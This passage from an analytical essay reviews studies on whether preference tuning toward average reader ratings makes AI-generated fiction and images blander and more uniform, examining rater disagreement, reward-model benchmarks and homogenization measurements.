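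Two smaller tests add a little evidence. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without being told who wrote them, and the AI stories came out slightly ahead. The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked visitors to rate them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they preferred the AI ones, even though the human authors had won awards. Lawrence's fans aren't a representative sample, but they do read fiction for pleasure.

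Experts were less likely than general readers to prefer AI writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). AI models and writers with master's degrees in creative writing imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 readers with the same kind of degree and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in blind pairs. For writing quality, the experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages are calculated from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which divide the odds of an AI passage winning by the odds of a human one winning.

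*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar gap. By majority vote on 150 comparisons per group, experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% and lay judges in 44.0%. In both papers, experts preferred the AI passages once developers had fine-tuned a model on a single author's books, so they weren't objecting to machine writing as such.

If a developer pooled one vote from each of Chakrabarty and colleagues' 544 readers, the AI passages would still win about 56% of the time. The experts' strong objections would lower the figure by less than two points. A utilitarian can accept this if the 544 readers resemble the audience. But saying that "general readers prefer it" overstates their agreement with each other about quality, which was only 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Marco and colleagues similarly conclude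 that AI texts do well when their features match what a particular group of readers values, which helps explain why studies with different readers have reached conflicting results.

These comparisons support the defense only indirectly, because they are between AI models and people, not between the same models trained toward different targets. They can't show that optimizing for the average rating made the writing more popular. Each participant also read very few AI works, and someone who enjoys one story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias may be tired of such stories by the tenth.

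### Readers the average leaves out

A story that everybody rates 7 has the same mean rating as one that half of readers rate 10 and half rate 4. Optimizing for the mean treats the two as equally good, although the second leaves half of its readers much less satisfied. A developer could avoid this by subtracting a penalty for the spread of the ratings, but that would favor compromises even more. So for a single story, concern about unequal satisfaction is a reason to write something inoffensive.

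Over many requests, the same concern can count against the average, because when taste splits 60/40 and the majority's favorite has the best average, the same 40% lose out every time. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that preference tuning may follow a majority and ignore a minority. Distortion can't measure this because it compares averages. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead examines how the loss arises across participants and groups. A utilitarian can answer that any single style leaves somebody out and that the majority's style leaves out the fewest people, which is reasonable if the model can have only one style.

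Other readers want one extraordinary story and don't much mind how many bad ones they have to abandon first. A hundred stories rated 7 are of little use to them, and they would take the coin toss between a 9 and a 3. The utilitarian can accommodate them by scoring each set of stories on how highly readers rate their favorite in it, averaged over all readers. This objection is therefore to scoring stories one at a time. It also applies less to someone who needs a birthday card poem by this afternoon and would be happy with a 7.

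The best defense of optimizing for the average is that a default affects only people who don't ask for something else. Gemini wrote a surreal shutdown story because Sathya and colleagues asked for a surreal tone, and a reader who hates ornate prose can say so in a few words. If models follow such requests well, a default tuned to the average does little harm to people with unusual tastes.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment offers a partial test, since their prompts asked for a particular author's style and included examples. General readers found the AI imitations about as faithful to the author as the human ones. The experts preferred the human imitations about 71% of the time, and Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the AI passages. Although the models imitated 50 different authors, almost all of their passages had something recognizable in common. Among the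 experts, features of the prose, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link between being easy to detect and being less popular. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long superseded, so current models may follow this kind of request better.

Guo and colleagues complain that image models override users who ask for something ugly. That is an objection to models ignoring requests more than to their defaulting to average taste. But even a model that follows every request only helps people who know what to ask for. Someone who has never read a surreal story is unlikely to request one, though they might love it.

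## How much readers disagree, and whether reward models register it

The averaging explanation holds only if readers disagree because they have different, stable tastes, rather than because their answers change with their mood. Developers usually ask each person about each work only once, so most preference data can't separate these two causes.

### Split taste or noise

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 painting experts judged some pairs of paintings twice. Depending on the expert, the two answers matched between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Since even experts are inconsistent, we shouldn't expect two people with identical taste to agree more often than one person agrees with themselves.

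How often raters repeat their own choices can be used to estimate how much of their disagreement comes from taste rather than slips. Suppose two raters each repeat their own choices 85% of the time. If they had the same taste and their slips were independent, they would agree 85% of the time. If they had opposite tastes, they would agree 15% of the time. If they actually agree on 70% of pairs, their real preferences match on (70 − 15)/(85 − 15), or about 79% of pairs, and differ on the other 21%. The estimate assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair. It also overstates the difference in taste if people remember their first answers, because they then look more consistent than they are.

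Without knowing how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with themselves, we can't say how much of their disagreement with each other was taste.

Asking raters the same question more than once can also protect those with unusual taste. The painting project flagged for review the experts whose rankings were furthest from the group's. That is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it also catches those with unusual taste. Only the careless raters should also have low agreement with their own earlier answers.

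Researchers also need many raters per work, because three, the typical number in preference datasets, can't reliably show how divided readers are. If readers are evenly split between two stories, three raters will all pick the same one a quarter of the time. If 80% of readers prefer one story, three raters will still disagree 48% of the time.

With enough raters, the shape of the ratings becomes visible. A story can have widely scattered ratings without having two camps, and common measures of disagreement don't separate the two cases. One of them is Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and highest when every rating is equally common. Standard deviation measures how far ratings typically are from their mean. On a scale from 1 to 5:

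| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 1, half give 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A fifth give each rating | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Half give 3, half give 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Entropy ignores the distance between ratings. A story that people either love or hate has the same entropy as one they find either fair or fairly good, and a story with evenly scattered ratings has more than twice as much. Standard deviation is highest for the story that people either love or hate, as the averaging explanation would require.

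Two peaks in a story's ratings still don't prove that there are two kinds of reader. Perhaps half of the raters thought the story ignored its prompt. If taste is the cause, the same people should end up on the same side when they rate similar stories. Each participant in the study of gray geometric patterns rated all of them, which is useful for checking this kind of consistency.

Psychologists use similar data to separate shared from individual taste. They treat a rating as the sum of the work's general popularity, the rater's overall generosity, the rater's particular liking for that work, and noise. They need repeated ratings to separate the particular liking from the noise. Johannes Hönekopp estimated in 2006 that shared and individual taste matter about equally in judgments of how attractive a face is. In 2018, Edward Vessel and colleagues reported that people's tastes overlap more for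 faces and natural landscapes than for architecture and artworks. Stories and generated pictures are presumably more like artworks than like faces or landscapes, so individual taste should matter a good deal in how people rate them.

Besides a large individual component, the averaging explanation requires that some stories divide readers much more than others do. If every story provoked the same spread of personal reactions, no story would be more of a compromise than another.

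### Twenty-five raters for every response

The largest set of ratings with enough per response to look for disagreement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 50 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and gathered answers from many models. The answers were often very similar, so the researchers sorted them into 15 clusters per request and picked one from each. Twenty-five people rated each of these 750 responses from 1 to 5. The researchers also collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses, using a five-step scale from "much better" through "similar" to "much worse". In total, 2,296 people, mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada, made 31,250 judgments.

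The raters disagreed a lot. Most pairs had fairly high entropy, and for some, the five options got almost equal support. But Jiang and colleagues report no repeated judgments by the same person, and the average rater gave only about 14 judgments. The data therefore show how widely opinions varied on each response but can't establish stable differences in taste.

The instructions may also have reduced the role of taste. Raters had to judge how well a response achieved the user's goal, and the description of a rating of 5 includes relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness. One request was for a Google ad for mobile car detailing, and people can disagree about how good such an ad is without loving or hating it.

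Jiang and colleagues then tested whether automated scores follow the average human rating, using six reward models and four model judges, which are general language models prompted to rate a response. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the responses exactly as the average human rating did, and 0 would mean no relationship. Correlations across all 750 responses were low, averaging 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for judges. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46.

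On responses that divided the raters, the correlation usually fell, but how far depends on the definition of "divided". The table compares entropy with a simpler measure, the share of raters who didn't choose the most common rating:

| Responses | Reward models, by entropy | Judges, by entropy | Reward models, by share | Judges, by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
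| 120 most divided | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 60 most divided | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 30 most divided | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Reward models lose all their agreement with people on the 30 most divided responses when disagreement is measured by entropy, but they do slightly better there than overall when the simpler measure is used. A correlation based on only 30 responses can easily be off by 0.2, so neither figure is strong evidence. Jiang and colleagues tried six measures of disagreement and describe the results as consistent, which seems generous. None of the six accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so they can't be used to identify works that some people love and others hate.

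Some of the drop would happen even with a perfect reward model. A response has high entropy when its ratings are scattered over the whole scale, which puts its mean close to 3. The most divided responses therefore have similar means, which leaves little variation to predict. Their means are also less certain because their ratings vary more.

Suppose the true means of all the responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error from using only 25 raters is 0.2. A reward model that predicted every true mean exactly would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the measured means. Now suppose that among the most divided responses, the true means have a standard deviation of only 0.2 and the error is 0.28. The same perfect model would have a correlation of about 0.58. These numbers are invented, but a smaller spread in the true means and a larger error will always lower a perfect model's correlation.

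For pairs, the problem is in the definition itself. Jiang and colleagues calculate disagreement as

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the "similar" votes) / all votes

Disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.5 both when 12 raters prefer each response and one calls them similar, and when all 25 raters call them similar. The formula simplifies to one half minus half of the winner's margin, so it measures how close the vote was. Like a Bradley-Terry reward model, it does not distinguish a pair that splits readers into strongly opposed groups from a pair that nobody can tell apart.

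On the 325 closest pairs, the correlation between score gaps and human preferences fell from 0.40 to 0.17 for the best reward model, and from 0.24 to 0.03 for GPT-4o as a judge. But on close pairs, one response's small lead among 25 raters is largely luck, which no model should be able to predict.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that reward models give quite different scores to responses that people rate about equally. The natural test would be to measure the score gaps between such responses, which a correlation doesn't do. If the claim is right, it matters for creative work, because training magnifies mistaken gaps as much as real ones. Suppose readers rate two stories equally, but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.5 points higher. If both stories started out equally likely and β is 0.1, the ideal tuned model becomes about 148 times as likely to write the higher-scored story as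 the other, as if a strong majority of readers had preferred it.

### Weak judges or divided readers

Researchers more often test a reward model by how often it picks the work people preferred. A low score can mean that the model judges poorly, or that people were too divided for anything to have predicted the answer.

Disagreement among readers limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose three random readers decide each pair by majority vote, and a perfect model always picks the work that most of the population prefers. If the population splits 60/40, the three readers will agree with the model 65% of the time, so 65% is the highest accuracy possible. The limit is 78% with a 70/30 split and 97% with a 90/10 split. An accuracy near 50% therefore indicates a poor model only if readers mostly agree.

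*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, from poetry and fiction to speeches and product reviews. Standard reward models, which turn a text directly into a score, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The headline figure for reward models that write out their reasoning first is 81.8%.

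The selection process should make the pairs easier to predict. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated filter removed those with serious errors. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two out of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The two-out-of-three rule filters out little by itself, because three people choosing between two options always produce a majority unless someone calls a tie. The one-point gap filters out more, because it removes pairs that the annotators found about equally good.

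Ying and colleagues also gave the annotators eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements over practice examples. The scoring guide reserves a 3 for creative work with stylistic flair and gives a 2 to competent but predictable work. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model's ratings match those of annotators who were taught to prefer originality. It doesn't measure what readers in general enjoy or how much they disagree.

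The 81.8% therefore helps to settle what the low scores mean. If one model can predict the English labels that well, the annotators weren't hopelessly divided, and a model near 50% is either weak or has learned to like something else. But the contrast between standard and reasoning models is much less clean than the two headline figures suggest:

| Reward model | Reasons first? | English | Chinese |
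|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% is the best model's score in its better language, while the 52.7% averages four models over both languages. One of those four, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to Skywork-Gemma's in every genre, which may be a copying error. RM-Mistral, which doesn't reason, did as well in English as the larger DeepSeek-based reasoning model. Its score of 62.6% is far above chance for 1,200 pairs.

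The paper emphasizes that individual models' accuracy varies from 18.2% in one genre to over 80% in another. The 18.2% is for Chinese poetry, where nearly all of the scores are multiples of one eleventh. Apparently there were only about 11 pairs, so that score may be two correct answers out of 11, which is weak evidence about either models or readers.

Models did better on LitBench, the benchmark built from Reddit votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on LitBench, agreed with the votes on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. The best reward models were much smaller, but reached 78% after training on LitBench's much larger training set. (All of the models in both benchmarks are now old, and newer judges may well do better.) Training a model to explain itself before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%, whereas Ying and colleagues' best result suggests that reasoning helps.

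Besides filtering by upvotes, Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the winning story was posted later, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. They then balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won 65% of the time. A less filtered version of the training data had about 1.03 million pairs, more than 20 times as many as the final version. Most of this filtering is good practice, and models trained on the larger sets did worse on the test pairs. But the test pairs went through the same filters, so 78% is the accuracy on pairs with a clear winner. The accuracy on all pairs would probably be lower, partly because readers themselves disagree more about the closer ones.

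In a smaller experiment, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each batch. They showed each pair to 10 to 13 people, who chose the story the model had rated higher 56.4% of the time. That rate corresponds to a gap of only about 0.26 points on the Bradley-Terry scale between the best and worst of 64 stories.

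Several things could explain such a small gap. The stories may have been so similar that readers had little reason to prefer one over the other. The reward model may not have generalized well from human stories on Reddit to AI stories. Or readers may have had strong but opposite preferences. The pooled 56.4% is compatible with all three explanations. The votes on each pair, together with a question about how strongly readers felt, could help distinguish them.

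Some evidence suggests that the same reward model transfers poorly. On collections made up largely of edited AI drafts, it was right only 47% to 67% of the time, and it was close to chance on most of them. This may be partly because a different audience supplied the labels. A model trained on r/WritingPrompts upvotes learns one community's taste, and professional writers who edit AI prose may want something else.

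### Removing disagreement before training

Both benchmarks drop close contests to get reliable labels. Developers do the same with training data, sometimes much more aggressively. This changes the averaging explanation, because a reward model can't average disagreements that are missing from its training data.

To build HPSv3, a reward model for images, the developers first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, with what *HPSv3* (2025) calls an 80% convergence rate. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and the developers trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. For images from Midjourney, they instead took the labels directly from users on Discord.

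The entry test filters on taste as well as on attention. If a person's real preferences match the artists' answers at a given rate, the chance of passing on one try is:

| Match with the artists | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

If the 80% convergence rate means that a typical artist agreed with the final answer 80% of the time, more than a third of such artists would fail the test. Someone who disagrees with the artists on 40% of pairs would almost never pass, however thoughtful their reasons.

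The effect of the confidence rule depends on what "confidence" means, which the paper doesn't specify. If it means the share of annotators who agree, the vote has to be unanimous, since even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. If it means statistical confidence that a majority exists, 14 out of 19 is enough. Consider a pair on which the population of annotators splits 60/40. If the vote must be unanimous, the pair has about a 1% chance of being kept with 9 annotators and almost none with 19. If a statistically confident majority is enough, it has about a 17% chance with 19.

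There are good reasons for such a filter. The annotators judged images on prompt match and coherence as well as beauty, and a pair they disagree on may just contain two equally good images. The developers also built the training loss to handle what *HPSv3* describes as uncertainty or errors caused by annotators. That description fits mistakes, but a firm minority preference looks the same in the data.

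Guo and colleagues object that unconventional tastes would appear in the discarded disagreement, and add that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. Their objection is plausible, but it would be stronger if they had examined the discarded pairs, many of which may have been near-duplicates or mistakes. The dataset shows that developers can afford to collect up to 19 opinions on a pair, and they could keep all the votes instead of only the winner.

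Filtering out pairs that divide annotators complicates the averaging explanation. Annotators should split when they compare a polarizing image with a compromise, so the filter would drop most such pairs, and the reward model would rarely train on the comparisons that the explanation is about. If the model still scores the compromise higher, it must have learned to do so from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. Those pairs teach it widely shared tastes and train it to give obvious errors low scores. An image with an accidental six-fingered hand loses by a wide margin, so the reward model may give the same low score to an image for which a surrealist requested six fingers, even if half of all viewers would have loved it.

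## Whether preference-tuned work is measurably blander or more alike

Most studies of AI creative work test finished models, so if those models write similar stories, any stage of training could be the cause. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a researcher has to give a model the same prompts just before and just after that stage. A few projects come close to this, and they provide the most useful evidence.

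### Stories near the middle

Several people often answer the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, which gives researchers a human standard for comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from the forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models each write two stories per prompt. They chose human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer would be reacting to the other. An annotator then read one story and decided which of two others for the same prompt had the more similar narrative.

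Human annotators judged 100 of these sets. When an AI model had written the first story, they found a different model's story closer to it than a human one 91% of the time. When a person had written the first story, they still found the AI story closer to it than the other human story 73% of the time, although there were only 11 such sets.

An automated method that agreed with the annotators 82% of the time gave similar results on 53,240 sets. For most of the larger models, a story resembled the same model's other story more than the alternative in 80% to 90% of cases. For human stories, the figure was 31%. It fell to 6.8% when the alternatives came from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 was the judge, and only its most confident judgments counted. In those judgments, a leading model's story was nearly always closer to a person's story than another person's was.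 Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that such models converge on a generic "mean" narrative.

A story in the middle would win these comparisons. If each story is a point in space, the average squared distance between two random human stories is exactly twice the average squared distance from a human story to the center of all human stories. So if a model always writes the central story, its story will usually be closer to a given person's than another person's would be.

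A model's plots can fall in the middle of human plots without having the best average rating. A model could produce such plots by choosing the most likely development at every turn, even if no reader had rated anything. We would expect the same finding whether training averaged opposing tastes or taught the model to favor familiar plots.

Thennal D K and Hatzel compared versions of a small Olmo 3 model taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and after reinforcement learning. They left out the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories. The fine-tuned version repeated its own narratives less than any other model they tested, and preference optimization made it more repetitive. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choices more random, made the model much less repetitive before preference optimization but hardly helped afterward. These results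 suggest that preference tuning narrows the range of a model's plots, but they come from one small model and 44 prompts.

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories that five finished models wrote for 10,248 prompts, using 213 features such as how the plot resolves and whose viewpoint the story follows. Stories by different models for the same prompt were 41% closer than stories by different models for separate prompts on similar subjects.

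The shared prompts could explain some of this convergence, since people who follow the same prompt would also write more similar stories than people who follow different ones. Sedaghat Payam had no suitable human stories for comparison, because the prompts in the collection had come from the human stories. He tried ignoring the features most closely related to each prompt, which barely changed the result, but this removed only about two of the 213 features. He cautions that the figure doesn't measure a tendency independent of the prompt.

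### What survives of the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each response, but they are better known for measuring how similar the responses are. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then compared the answers' embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

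Some answers were identical. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The match is less surprising because the models come from the same family. Jiang and colleagues did not test any model before and after preference tuning, and they leave the cause of the similarity open.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of the paper's main claims. The best-known is that when 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, from a different set of 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. In new answers from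 15 models, the river appeared in 80.5%, with 36 other comparisons sharing the rest, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. (Some answers offered several metaphors.)

The two-cluster description is wrong, but the new answers still varied little. Of those that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Time is also a favorable example for Jiang and colleagues, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

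Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a length and format, so their similarity will be far above 0.1 even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that express different ideas about the same subject, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they sorted answers into ideas.

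In a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a real but smaller effect. But any collection with some recurring ideas would show such an excess, and people repeat ideas too, such as the river as a metaphor for time, which is one of the oldest.

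The remaining dispute is over how to make answers more varied. After min-p failed to help much, Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, and that they got more varied answers just by rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and they could classify fewer answers.

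Thennal D K and Hatzel had less success with stories. They showed each model all the earlier AI stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much more like each other than like human stories. Stock plots may be harder to steer a model away from than stock metaphors.

In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious on all three points. They refer to two "visually prominent regions" of a plot, say that the unrelated answers aren't a matched baseline, and describe training as one part of a broader solution. The finding that a single model repeats itself a lot still holds, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 within the newer models they tested, but what this measurement means is uncertain.

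They also tried to collect human answers to compare with the models', but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that most participants had used AI. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did compare chatbots with people. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and that the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike. This is better evidence that different models converge, but all the chatbots were finished products, so the experiment doesn't link the convergence to preference tuning, let alone to averaging.

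### Alike in meaning, different in manner

An embedding can also miss much of what a reader would notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and similarity of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the correlation with form wasn't statistically significant. Matching the responses sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning, at 0.61.

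They then compared 18 finished models on 25 measures, using at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests. For each measure, they calculated

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn from all models and requests. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close together as answers from a single model, and 0 if they are no closer than random pairs.

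| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole text (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.80 |
| Exact wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

Models therefore tend to give similar answers in different words, and each opens and closes its answers in its own way. But the 0.91 has the same weakness as Jiang and colleagues' baseline, because random pairs mostly answer unrelated requests. Their embeddings are therefore far apart, which pushes N toward 1. Answers from different models are still 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model.

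Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 within-model measures that changed significantly. But different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 between-model measures that changed significantly, even though their embeddings moved 10% closer.

This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the averaging explanation. If every company tuned its models toward the same average reader, we might expect the models to grow more alike in style as well as meaning. But companies use different raters, and a typical reader may not care how an answer opens.

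Qiu and colleagues also compared two sets of models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages of training. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference optimization and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference optimization reduced the distance by about a third, and the wording became more similar too. Of all the measurements of similarity between models, this is the most direct evidence that preference tuning makes their answers more alike. Both sets of models come from the Allen Institute, so they may have converged partly because of shared training data. The answers also became more different in some ways, including their openings and use of headers.

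### People who write with AI

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers plot ideas from an AI model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative than those written without AI help, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike.

Later research mostly agrees. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. Using AI made people's work slightly more alike, especially when they came up with ideas for a specific problem. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the measurements follow bell curves, a random result from the AI condition would show more similarity than one from the other condition about 59% of the time, compared with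 50% if AI had no effect.

These studies can't isolate the effect of preference tuning because they compare work made with a model to work made without one. If a hundred writers asked the same novelist for plot ideas, their stories would probably become more alike too, without any preference tuning. De Rooij and Biskjaer make a similar point when they compare their results to fixation, the tendency of people who have seen an example to stay close to it.

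How people use a model also affects how alike their work is. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment with 300 plots that AI wrote in the roles of ten personas. Writers who saw these plots didn't lose the variety that writers in the original experiment had lost.

A better test would give some writers a base model and others a tuned version of it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He that comes close. People wrote essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, and only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. This points to the training that followed the base model, but that training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning. The participants also wrote arguments rather than fiction.

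### Less conflict and more neutral sentences

Other researchers have looked for blandness in the stories' tone and plot. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot, in which someone in a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found a livelier formula in novels by Chinese models, in which a hero sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs.

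Characters in AI stories aren't necessarily flat. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that they were more likely than characters in human stories to change during the plot, for example from sad to joyful. They were also more often symbolic, which the researchers take as a hint of hidden lessons. Still, a story that ends in joy and a lesson is fairly safe.

All three projects used finished models. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed one Olmo model with 32 billion parameters through its training to see when the blandness appears. The researchers took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a writing workshop and 100 from a public website. They cut each story off at four points, had every version of the model continue it, and compared the continuations with what the human author had written next.

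A classifier labeled each sentence with its main emotion. For the *New Yorker* stories, it gave these results:

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's writing was melodramatic, and training overcorrected. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning, so the writing kept some emotion.

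Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly each story moved between topics, since human authors tend to dwell on one thing and then jump to another. For style, they measured how much the continuations varied from story to story:

| Stage | Unevenness of topic shifts | Variation in style (human authors = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
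| Preference optimization | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

Preference optimization flattened the topic shifts about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, and it removed about 40% of the remaining variation in style. When the model continued the same opening five times, preference optimization caused most of the loss of variation. Variation among the five continuations fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning, and to around 40% after preference optimization. In the earlier measurements of Olmo 3, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning was the main cause of lost variety. The two results needn't conflict, because Li and colleagues measured style in continuations, while the others measured meaning in complete answers. The change after supervised fine-tuning is also harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues had to prompt the base model differently.

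Three other model families, for which only the base and finished models were compared, changed in the same direction. On *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 68% to 39% for Qwen2.5, from 68% to 35% for Llama 3.1 and from 55% to 33% for Gemma 3. Human authors were at 41%, so these finished models were closer to *The New Yorker* than their base models had been. Training made the writing of all four families less intense, but only Olmo, at about 20%, ended up far below the magazine.

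Olmo's style moved away from that of *The New Yorker* at nearly every stage of training. Because the magazine is professionally edited, Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that training removes excess as a good editor would. I find this fairly convincing for Olmo, but the emotional measurements of the other model families make the editing explanation more plausible for them. Neutral sentences can also be tense, such as one describing someone quietly putting a knife in a drawer, and Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

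The final model wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection the opening came from, and that style was closer to the workshop and website stories than to *The New Yorker*. If most raters prefer accessible fiction, optimizing their average rating could produce this result, but the style would then be something like the majority's favorite rather than a compromise that nobody loves. Li and colleagues list other possible causes, including too much practical prose in the fine-tuning examples, but they didn't alter the training data to test any of them. Their results also don't show who chose the winning answers during preference optimization. If an AI model did, there may have been no group of readers whose tastes could be averaged.

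### Asking for an ugly picture

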